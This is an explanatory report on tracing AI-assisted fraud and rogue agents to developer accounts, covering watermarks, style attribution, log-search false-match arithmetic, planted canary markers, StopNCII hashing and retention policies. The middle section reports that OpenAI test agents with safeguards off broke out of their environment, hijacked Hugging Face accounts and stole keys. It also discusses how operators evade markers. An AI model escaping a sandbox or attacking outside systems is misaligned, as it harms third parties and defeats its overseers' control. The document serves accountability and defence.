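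Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry a watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In several older models, it may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. According to InfoQ (2026), Google has built its own watermark, SynthID, into Gemini.

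OpenAI's coverage is narrower. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Customers who build on its models can choose to add one. A worker in a Cambodian scam compound would therefore receive marked text from Claude but probably not from ChatGPT, unless OpenAI treated the account as European.

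The EU code also does not require a watermark on text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, which excludes many scam messages. The code's first draft would have required developers to keep logs or fingerprints of outputs "where necessary", but the final version makes this optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. This change is unhelpful for fraud inquiries because a text watermark need not identify the customer. Claude's watermark, for example, contains no information about the user, organisation or chat.

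A match also doesn't show who made up the story. If Claude translates a worker's letter, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. Claude's involvement can also go undetected. If it only corrects the punctuation, the letter may contain too little of its text to detect, and if the worker puts Claude's letter through a different translation program, the watermark may disappear.

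Victims can't yet run these tests themselves. Anthropic offers its detector to approved organisations, including police forces, regulators and researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased release that starts with researchers. Each developer has its own key, so an officer with Paul's letters would have to run them through each company's detector. But a positive result would suggest which developer to ask for a log search.

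### Guessing the model from its style

Style tests don't need a log or a key, so a bank could run one without a developer's help. They have recently become very accurate at identifying text from some developers' models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They asked other models who wrote each one, without giving them a list of candidates.

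The best of these, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight companies. It also rarely identified the exact model, doing so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Fable 5.2 and two other leading models wrongly attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. One likely reason is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's outputs and its model picks up their style. Suppose that Claude and Kimi K3 each wrote 100 scam letters. If all of Claude's letters and 89 of Kimi's were attributed to Claude, 47% of the letters attributed to Claude would be Kimi's. Anthropic could search its logs thoroughly for those letters without finding any of them.

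*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) describes ATLAS, a method that does well on shorter texts. ATLAS uses a language model adapted separately to the writing of each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. To classify a text, it compares how well each adapted version predicts the text's tokens. It limits each token's influence so that one unusual word can't decide the result.

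On texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, ATLAS identified the correct model family 99.7% of the time when the subject area and model versions were familiar. Accuracy was 98.0% on new subject areas, 84.3% on newer model versions and 74.3% when both changed. The last figure is probably the best guide to scam messages, which differ from the training texts and often come from new models. Accuracy on scam messages may be even lower, because ATLAS assigns every text to one of its five families, even text that came from none of them.

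Punctuation is a weaker clue. Desai and colleagues found that their models associated spaced dashes with Claude and curly quotation marks with GPT. A phone or messaging app can change this punctuation automatically, and scammers can ask a model to avoid it. *SurfacePrint* (2026), a study of typographic clues, warns that its detector should never be the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

None of these tests used scam messages that a person had edited. A style match can suggest which developer to contact first, but it is too weak to justify an accusation.

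### How many reports could lead to a session

Even a very good matching method can identify only some of the offenders in a set of reports. Suppose a developer receives N scam reports. Let a be the share in which AI wrote or edited the message, d the share of those in which the offender used this developer's service, l the share of those still in the logs, and m the share of those that the search can match. Then:

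reports matched to the right session = N × a × d × l × m

The shares in this example are invented.

| Step | Share that remains | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Scam reports received | | 10,000 |
| AI wrote or edited the message | 50% | 5,000 |
| The offender used this developer's service | 30% | 1,500 |
| The developer still has the log | 60% | 900 |
| The search can match the text | 40% | 360 |

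The developer finds the right session for 3.6% of the reports, which might still cover dozens of campaigns. But the result depends heavily on the share of messages that AI had a part in. If that share were only 10%, the developer would find 72 sessions.

That share is hard to measure. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints depends partly on what victims noticed. Researchers could instead run a detector on a large sample of scam messages, and the best detectors now very rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. However, the texts in the full collection averaged 751 words, far longer than most scam messages.

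The answer also depends on what counts as AI-written. Drafts that a model only polished are harder to detect. Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of texts that a model had planned and written, but only 81.2% of those in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. Some test collections counted a text as AI-written even if a model had changed only about 2% of its words, whereas Pangram ignores such light edits. Two careful studies of the same scam messages could therefore report quite different shares of AI-written text.

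A detector also needs to read the part of the message that contains the scam. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that APWG members reported between June 2025 and June 2026. About 139,000 had PDF attachments, which usually contained the false story, while the email itself contained little text. A study or log search that used only the email's text would miss most of what the offender wrote in these cases.

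No search method can overcome the limit on the second share, d, because a model running on an offender's own machine leaves no log with its developer. Watermarks don't solve this, because the usual methods add them while the model is choosing words, and whoever runs the model can skip that step. Google has released its text watermark for other developers to use, but a scammer has no reason to install it. A style test might identify the model family but wouldn't lead to an account. If developers get better at matching reports to accounts, more offenders will probably switch to models they run themselves.

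### False matches among billions of outputs

The 360 correct matches are useful only if the developer can tell them from the wrong ones. If it compares a reported message with n innocent outputs, and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, then:

expected false matches = n × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−np)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer stores 100 million outputs a day for 30 days, and that the false-match rate is one in a billion. A search of all 3 billion outputs would match three innocent sessions on average, with a 95% chance of matching at least one.

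Assuming one false match per billion comparisons is not especially pessimistic. In the experiment by Krishna and colleagues, 1% of human-written passages wrongly matched at least one of 15 million outputs. If the comparisons were independent, that is about 0.7 false matches per billion comparisons. The rate for love letters could be much higher.

The developer can make fewer comparisons by searching only the period just before the victim received the message. The table applies this limit to all 10,000 reports, assuming that the search still finds the same 360 correct sessions.

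| Period searched | Outputs compared per report | False matches per report | False matches in total | Share of all matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 billion | 3 | 30,000 | 99% |
| One day | 100 million | 0.1 | 1,000 | 74% |
| One hour | 4.2 million | 0.004 | 42 | 10% |

Nearly three-quarters of the matches from the one-day search are wrong. The chance of a false match is only about 10% for a single report, but, as with the voice clips, most of the 10,000 reports have no correct match to find.

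Searching one hour of stored outputs is much better than searching a longer period if the worker wrote the message during a live chat and the platform can supply the exact time. But it would miss an opening message that the worker prepared weeks earlier and sent to hundreds of people. The developer could start with one hour and search a longer period only for long or unusual messages, which produce fewer false matches.

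Several messages from the same victim are stronger evidence than one. Suppose the developer has 50 million accounts with two outputs each per day, and two of Clara's letters match the same account on different days. A given innocent account has a (2 × 10⁻⁹)² chance of matching both, so the expected number of innocent accounts that do is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or practically zero.

That calculation assumes the two false matches are independent, which may be wrong. A romance novelist, or someone who writes dating messages for clients, could match many of Clara's letters for the same innocent reason. Matching on Paul's own messages, or on distinctive wording that an investigator had planted in the conversation, would be less likely to cause this mistake.

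### From a matched session to an offender

Finding the right session does not prove that the user intended fraud, as with the travel agency's copied advertisement. A translator may have worked on Clara's letter for a client without knowing what it was for. If the account belongs to a company that resells access to a model, the company may never have seen the letter, and closing the account would also cut off its other customers.

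The person who typed the prompt may also be a trafficking victim with little choice. Closing the account could still protect Paul and other targets, but the developer should not assume that person was responsible for the operation.

The rest of the account's activity is usually better evidence of intent than the matched letter. A novelist might ask for letters from a widowed architect, but would have little reason to paste in replies from a dozen real people, keep records of their savings and ask for fake trading screens. If the developer finds this pattern, it has a strong case for closing the account, even if it can't show that its model wrote every word Paul received.

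## Tracing an AI agent with planted markers

Even an expert victim with detailed records may not know which company to ask for a log search. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack within hours. It still didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether a company was hosting that model.

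Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from one of its internal tests. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. The case shows that a victim with skilled staff and good logs can be unable to identify the developer whose models attacked it. It is not evidence about how developers catch offenders, because no customer had misused a model.

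### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI later described the sequence in a technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, it began investigating an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, with no sign yet of a connection to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (access keys) among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the keys, two of which it had already replaced because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

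Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed much the same ending from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face's later timeline is consistent with it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary, according to which the company recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, partly from logs on an outside server the agent had used as a base. The last of these actions was on 13 July, a week before the companies made the link.

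On its own, the server name could also have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI, so it isn't clear that Hugging Face should have followed it up sooner. The matching keys were much better evidence, but OpenAI found them while investigating something else.

A quicker way to ask might have helped even earlier. OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses in May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says it has no evidence that its agents' activity there in late May was connected to the July intrusion.

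### Planting a marker on purpose

The stolen keys were unusual strings that the agents had picked up from the victim, and they later turned up in files OpenAI could read. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes creating such a link deliberately. Someone plants a distinctive marker, which the paper calls a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company hosting the model then searches its session logs for the marker.

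The protocol involves four parties besides the agent. The victim reports the harm. The operator runs the agent and holds the account used to pay for the model. The vendor hosts the model, and may be its developer or a company that hosts other developers' open models. The authority, such as a police force, a platform's abuse team or an internet provider, plants the marker and sends the request. The authority can see what the agent does but not whose account is behind it. The vendor can see the account and the text entering the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere.

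Suppose a badly configured agent checks prices on a small shop's website thousands of times an hour, slowing it down for customers. The shop complains to its hosting company, which acts as the authority. The process would then have four steps:

1. The hosting company adds an invented product code, such as KTL-58Q2-V9X, to the page that the agent keeps requesting.
2. It records that the agent loaded the page at 14:03, and asks every participating vendor to search for the code between 14:02 and 14:05. The extra minutes allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
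3. Each vendor searches the text that entered its models in sessions active during those three minutes. The hosting company sees none of the other customers' sessions.
4. A vendor that finds the code produces a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn the customer or suspend the agent, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation or legal action.

The shop doesn't have to guess which model the agent uses, because the same request goes to every vendor. This is a major advantage over the forms on which victims are asked to name an AI system. The result leads to an account as well as a model.

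Planting a marker is easiest when the authority can contact the agent directly, for example by answering its messages or calling its phone line. If an agent were writing Clara's letters, a police officer could take over Paul's side of the conversation and mention an invented flight-booking reference. The agent would have to read the message to answer it, so the reference would reach the developer. If a human worker were writing the letters, the reference would reach the developer only if the worker pasted the message into the chatbot, perhaps hours later. The officer would need a longer search period, but an unusual enough reference should still be unique.

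Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go. If an agent is working through a company's staff list, the company can put a marker in the mailbox of someone further down the list and set an alert for when the agent reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the marker, but the mistake doesn't implicate another customer.

### Exact text and meaning

The product code is an exact-text marker, a distinctive string of characters that the vendor finds by searching its logs for an exact match. If the code is long and random, practically no other session will contain it.

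Ordinary processing can destroy such a code. A phone agent turns speech into text and may transcribe it incorrectly, a browsing agent may discard parts of a page, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary. Chocron and colleagues therefore also define a meaning-based marker, which is a property of the content, such as its subject, style, structure or emotional tone. For example, a caller might sound anxious and keep mentioning a sick dog. These properties can remain even if the wording changes completely, and the vendor detects them with a classifier.

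Many innocent callers are anxious, so a single property such as anxiety is not enough to identify anyone. The authority therefore secretly picks k properties at random from a list of n and plants all k. The vendor counts a session as a match if it detects at least m of them. With n = 30 and k = 5, there are 142,506 possible combinations.

Suppose that k = 5, m = 4, and each property appears in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. An innocent session matches if it happens to contain exactly four of the five properties, or all five:

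chance of a false match = 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00046

Among 100,000 innocent sessions, the vendor should expect 46 false matches. Requiring all five properties would reduce that to one, but the vendor would then miss the agent whenever the classifier overlooked even one property.

Real properties are unlikely to be independent. For example, an anxious caller is more likely to repeat things, ask for reassurance and speak in unfinished sentences. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 callers are very distressed and each has a 60% chance of showing any given property, while the rate among the other 99,000 is about 9.5%. Each property still appears in 10% of all sessions, but about 337 of the distressed callers would match at least four properties, along with 37 of the others. The total is 374 false matches, eight times as many as before.

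Chocron and colleagues chose properties with similar frequencies, which stops a few very common ones from dominating. They acknowledge that this does not determine how often the properties occur together, so they measured false matches directly.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested agents that hold conversations, read web pages and attack websites.

For conversations, a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote 200,000 exchanges of twelve messages each on everyday topics. It then rewrote some of the user's messages to add writing habits from a list of 30. The detector was a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

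For web pages, the researchers planted markers in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. They used a text classifier to look for the 28 properties, which described kinds of page, such as a news site, a charity or a travel company.

The attacking agent, built on another Qwen model, tried to find hidden text strings on 15 purpose-built websites with security flaws. The researchers added the same kinds of properties to these sites and used 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches.

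Exact-text markers worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to remove them. The search found every code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in the test websites' responses. On ordinary web pages, the main difficulty was getting the marker to the model. The best visible markers still reached it more than 60% of the time when another model condensed the page first.

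Meaning-based markers were less precise. The table shows results when no one attempted evasion, and its last column gives the number of false matches expected in 100,000 innocent sessions.

| Agent | Properties planted (k) | Needed for a match (m) | Marked sessions found | False-match rate | False matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversation | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
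| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| Web | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Attack | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Attack | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

With the same k and m, the web test had a false-match rate of 10.6%, compared with 0.046% in the worked example. Some of that difference must come from properties that occur more than 10% of the time or that the classifier detects by mistake. But the attack results suggest that properties also tend to occur together. In those results, an unmarked session triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors were independent, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would match at least five of seven properties, but 3.8% did.

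A vendor that receives a request could therefore find the right session but be unable to tell it apart from hundreds of wrong ones. The numbers may be lower in real traffic, where many sessions would concern unrelated topics, such as programming. Ranking the matches would also help if the marked session contained more of the properties than the innocent ones.

Repeating the test is probably a better solution. Suppose the authority plants nine new properties on a second day and each innocent account has one session in each search period. At the stricter conversation setting, an innocent account has a 0.2% chance of matching on each day. If the two days are independent, the expected number of innocent accounts that match on both is 0.4 (100,000 × 0.002²), compared with 200 on one day. The right account would match on both days in about 62% of cases (0.79²). The weakness is again the assumption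 of independence, since a helpline for anxious pet owners could match every day.

Detection rates may be lower in real cases. The marked web pages and attack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find the properties in, and the researchers did not test pages of equal length. The 96.4% rate for attacks comes from only 28 marked sessions. The conversations were about everyday assistance, and the same model wrote them and added the markers, so they would differ from what a police officer would write while imitating a frightened fraud victim.

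### The cost of searching

Search time depends mainly on how many sessions were active during the search period, because the vendor can ignore the rest of its logs. In a speed test on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, the time to find an exact-text marker rose in proportion to the number of documents. At that rate, 100,000 documents would take about eight times as long as 13,000. Searching the tokens the vendor already stores was about twice as fast as searching characters.

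Searching for meaning takes more work because a classifier has to assess every active session. The vendor can run the classifier on the text, or on the model's activations if it has kept them. Some vendors already run similar classifiers as safety checks. Keeping every customer's activations in case a request arrives would require extra storage, so the vendor may prefer to run the classifier on the stored text only when one arrives.

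Both kinds of search are much narrower than searching a month of outputs for one of Clara's letters, because the authority chooses the content and knows roughly when the agent read it.

### When the operator tries to hide

Operators who know about markers can try to remove them before the vendor's model receives the text. Exact-text markers do little to prevent this. They work best in cases like the price-checking agent, whose operator may not know about the problem and would probably welcome a warning.

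Meaning-based markers are harder to remove because the agent needs much of the same information to do its job, but the difficulty varies by task. When the operator knew the full list of possible properties but not which ones the authority had planted, detection fell from 96.9% to 93.9% in the web tests and from 96.4% to 19.2% in conversations. Web pages tend to express the same property in many places, while a short message may express it only once. Planting more properties improved detection in conversations but did not remove the weakness.

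Evasion can also make an agent worse at its task. In attack tests, it reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six planted properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven. There was no such drop with five properties, which the researchers attribute to the small number of sessions. Conversation agents lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages they received. A romance scammer might not accept this loss, because a victim would soon notice if Clara kept forgetting his daughter's name.

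The conversation result, which matters most for fraud, is discouraging. A large scam operation with technical staff could probably defeat markers in short messages. The method is more promising for tracing agents run by careless offenders or honest operators, at least until evasion becomes a standard feature of scam software. It doesn't help if the operator runs the model on their own machine.

### Reaching the agent in time

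An authority can plant a marker only while the agent is still reading. Paul reports the fraud after his money is gone, and by then Clara may have stopped replying. The intrusion at Hugging Face posed a different problem, because letting the agent continue until a marker could be planted would have given it more time to steal data.

Organisations that expect attacks could put a unique code in a decoy file and set an alert for when anyone opens it. If an attack triggered the alert, the organisation would have the marker and the time of the search without delaying its response.

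Fraud reports can also arrive early enough to reach the scammer. Scammers' numbers in the 7726 data typically stayed active for weeks, so a phone network could often use its own number to reply to a reported text, and the victim would not have to keep talking to the offender. The network would need to be sure that the reported number belonged to a scammer, or its investigator might end up messaging a stranger who had texted the wrong person.

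If the agent has already gone, the victim may still have text that the agent read. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as an exact-text marker if no other session in the search period contains it. Once Hugging Face had replaced the stolen keys, it could in principle have sent the old ones to several vendors and asked whether any session contained them. This would have worked only if the vendors still had the logs.

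### What vendors would have to agree to

In the July case, OpenAI would also have had to search its own research sessions, which a system designed to find customers' accounts could easily leave out. The protocol assumes that vendors answer honestly, which is harder to rely on when the account is the vendor's own. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, but another company could falsely reply that it had found nothing.

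Even an honest "no match" is hard to interpret. The agent may use another vendor, the vendor may keep no logs for that customer, or the classifier may have missed the marker. Vendors should therefore state whether they searched all the sessions in the period and, if not, roughly what share they left out.

Partial participation would still be useful. If three large vendors joined, an authority could investigate many agents without persuading every small hosting company to join. Offenders might move to companies that did not take part, though some would have to accept weaker models or less reliable service. If a match leads to a reseller's account, the reseller would have to search its own records for the customer.

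Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from several companies, but argue that this is too slow if agents cause large numbers of incidents. A vendor can handle one request a month by email, but the prospect of many more is a good reason to agree on a standard request in advance.

### Who should be allowed to ask

The protocol puts an authority between the victim and the vendor partly to spare vendors a flood of requests. This arrangement also prevents website owners from finding out who is behind the agents that visit their sites. If victims could ask vendors directly, a shop that wanted to know which competitor was checking its prices could falsely claim that the agent was attacking it.

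An authority could abuse the same power. Suppose a newspaper uses an agent to collect public documents about a corrupt minister. The ministry could put a marker on one of its pages, report the agent's visit as a cyberattack, and ask vendors which account had read the page. A correctly run search would then expose the journalist. A platform's abuse team might be tempted to do something similar to a researcher studying the platform.

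Under the researchers' safeguards, vendors accept requests only from authorities they have verified, require a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep records for auditors. These safeguards are sensible, but the vendor must still make the hardest judgment, whether the reported harm is real. Finding the marker proves only that an agent read the page, which may be legal, so the vendor should require evidence that does not depend on the marker, such as the messages a victim received or the server's record of the attack.

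The protocol allows the vendor either to act on the ranked list itself or to give it to the authority. With meaning-based markers, that list could contain 200 innocent customers, so the vendor should normally keep it until staff have ruled them out. Identifying a customer to the police should require proper legal process, and privacy law may restrict the search itself.

Vendors must also keep requests secret from the operator during an investigation, because a warning would let an offender stop using the account. But customers cannot challenge a search they never learn about, so after the investigation the vendor could tell those whose sessions its staff had read, unless a court had ordered it not to. It could also publish how many requests each type of authority made and how many the vendor refused, which would help outsiders notice if a ministry was asking unusually often.

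## StopNCII and the privacy of victims and users

When a developer searches its logs in response to a victim's report, it affects the privacy of both the victim and the customers whose conversations it searches. StopNCII is a free service for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. It protects the victim's privacy unusually well because the image never leaves their device.

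### Reporting an image without sending it

SWGfL, a British charity, runs StopNCII and developed it with Meta. Suppose a former partner threatens to post an intimate photo of a woman called Maya. According to *How StopNCII.org Works* and the site's *FAQ*, she would report it like this:

1. Maya selects the photo on her own phone.
2. Software on the phone calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image, and sends StopNCII only the hash.
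3. StopNCII gives her a case number, which she can use with a PIN to follow the case or withdraw it.
4. Participating companies compare the hash with images on their services. If one matches, they check whether it breaks their rules and, if so, remove it.

Maya doesn't have to give her name or email address, but this means nobody can recover her case if she loses the number or PIN.

By November 2025, people were using StopNCII to protect 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That is the number of images people have submitted, not the number of uploads blocked. The 17 partners listed then included Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, Bing, X and OnlyFans. British platforms now have a stronger reason to join. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services match images against StopNCII's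 database or one at least as good. Since 30 September 2026, platforms that don't use hash matching have had to show that their other methods work, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

None of the 17 partners is an AI image generator. Some belong to companies that also develop AI models, but SWGfL does not mention any checks on newly generated images. AI developers use hashes to detect other material. Anthropic, for example, checks uploads to its services for known images of child sexual abuse.

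### How two copies match

For photos, StopNCII uses perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One of them, PDQ, shrinks the photo to a small greyscale version. It then measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark, and records a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest.

To compare two photos, a company counts how many of the 256 bits in their hashes differ, and commonly declares a match if the count is 31 or lower. If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated photos would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ¼) = 8. A limit of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average, so chance alone would almost never produce a match. False matches mostly come from pictures that look alike at low resolution, such as two people in the same pose against a plain wall.

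Resizing a photo usually changes only a few bits of its hash, but cropping moves everything in the frame, and StopNCII warns that cropped or filtered copies may not match. Altered videos are even harder to match because StopNCII uses MD5 for them, an ordinary hash that changes completely if any part of the file changes. Saving a clip in another format is therefore enough to avoid a match.

Accepting more differing bits catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises more human checking in that case, and also when nobody has verified the hashes. StopNCII's staff never see the images, so they can't tell whether a hash comes from an intimate one. A politician could submit an embarrassing but fully clothed press photo, so the platform must do its own check.

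### New images and reworded texts

Maya can only hash an image she has. Campaigners told STV News that Ofcom's measures don't cover women whose attackers drugged them, and that some of these women are searching the internet for pictures they have never seen (*Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*).

For the same reason, StopNCII can't block the first copy of a deepfake. It accepts deepfakes, but Maya would have to obtain the picture first. An image generator would also gain little by comparing its output with StopNCII's hashes, because a new image has no earlier copy to match. Checking uploads would catch people who try to alter an intimate photo whose hash is already in the database. But it wouldn't catch someone who makes a deepfake from an ordinary clothed photo, because StopNCII doesn't accept those photos.

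The comparison could be more useful if an image generator's developer searched its own records for the hash of Maya's deepfake. The developer would need to keep a PDQ hash of every picture the generator made, along with the account and the time. It might then find the account that made the deepfake without Maya sending anyone the picture. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so a billion of them would fit in 32 gigabytes. StopNCII does not offer this kind of search, which would need Maya's permission because she asked companies to block a picture and may not want an investigation.

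Hashing is much less useful for scam texts. Moving one comma in Clara's letter completely changes its ordinary hash, and the searches by meaning that Krishna and colleagues tested missed most reworded short messages.

Hashes also don't hide short pieces of data well. A British bank account has a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit number, which gives 100 trillion combinations. A computer that tries a billion per second could test them all in about 28 hours and recover the account details from their hash. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but anyone with the key still can.

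### What a victim's report reveals

Paul therefore has to hand over some of the actual letters. Six weeks of messages may include his bank details, his health problems and his daughter's divorce, which she has not agreed to share. The photos of "Clara" may show a real person whose pictures the scammers stole.

Paul's bank could remove the names and account numbers and send only Clara's side of the conversation. But that would leave out Paul's messages, which may be the best search terms. The bank could first send a few long, unusual sentences that contain no private details, and send more only if the developer finds a match.

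Sexual images of children need a separate route because forwarding them may be illegal, even as evidence. StopNCII directs anyone who was under 18 in the picture to Take It Down, a similar service run by the American charity NCMEC. NCMEC also runs the CyberTipline, the national system for reporting child sexual exploitation.

### A million reports without an origin

The CyberTipline's recent figures show that the number of reports can be uninformative. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports, more than 1.5 million of which had some connection to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports with such a connection in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

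Most of the increase came from images that Amazon found while scanning data for training its models, not from people misusing AI. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the reports, but none contained information that anyone could act on, so they could not lead police to an offender or a child. According to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of the year concerned copies of known images of real victims, not AI-generated material. Amazon said that the data came from outside sources and that it could give no further details about the images' origin, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The scans may still have kept the images out of Amazon's models.

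About 37,000 reports, or 2.5% of the AI-related total, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, or tried to generate them by uploading a file. These reports are far more useful to an AI developer than the rest, particularly when they identify an account.

Fraud reports could have the same problem. If a bank sent a developer a million scam texts without saying when victims received them, the developer would have to search a month of logs for each one. At the false-match rate assumed earlier, that would produce about three million wrong matches, compared with about 4,000 if the bank included the exact hour each text was received.

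### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

A search also depends on the developer still having the conversation. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and the company's OpenAI developer documentation with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
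|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans |
| Use through the programming interface (API) | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default |
| Content linked to a breach of the rules | Longer, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 |
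| Zero-retention contract | Not kept, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Not normally kept |

Both companies may keep data longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic also keeps some chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them, but it removes identifying details, so these copies are unlikely to be traceable to an account. The API period may be shorter than the table shows. MPG One's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data?* cites Anthropic technical documentation stating that the company does not keep API conversations by default, except for its most capable models.

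The rules for zero-retention customers changed repeatedly in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for organisations with zero-retention contracts (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*). In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it said would make such storage unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By September, Anthropic was dropping its requirement after business customers objected, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

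The two companies' replacements are similar. In OpenAI's system, the customer stores the conversations or holds the keys that decrypt them. Software looks for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

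Neither company says these systems could search for a text that a victim reported. The developer would probably have to ask the customer to search. That could work if a scammer had stolen a bank's login or was using an honest company's writing app, but not if the customer was running the scam. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, so a scam compound is unlikely to have one.

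### Which reports arrive too late

Suppose the worker writes to Paul every day for 42 days and the developer deletes each conversation 30 days later. This could happen if the worker uses the API or deletes each chat the same day.

| Route | Report arrives | Days of writing still in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Paul reports directly | Day 45 | 28 of 42 |
| His bank takes ten more days to forward the report | Day 55 | 18 of 42 |
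| The police take two months to forward it | Day 105 | None |

The last conversation disappears after day 72. Clara's profile and opening message are gone even if Paul reports directly. If the worker had used ordinary saved chats and never deleted them, the developer would still have all the conversations on day 105. If Anthropic had flagged the sessions, it could keep them for up to two years, but filters rarely flag love letters as fraud.

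Thirty days is plenty for a scam text that someone forwards to 7726 the day it arrives, unless the scammer wrote it weeks earlier, but far too short for cases that developers discover through an incident database months later.

A developer doesn't have to finish its investigation within 30 days. It could run an automatic search as soon as a report arrives and save a locked copy of any matching session. Staff would read the copy only if further evidence justified it, and software would delete it after a fixed period if none arrived. The developer would keep a small number of innocent people's conversations for longer, but not everyone's.

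### Should developers keep logs for longer?

If the developer kept its logs for 90 days, the report the police forwarded on day 105 would still lead to 28 days of the worker's writing. Longer storage also helps detect misuse that nobody reports. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. It argues that such attacks, along with extortion and spying campaigns, may be visible only when software compares many requests over time.

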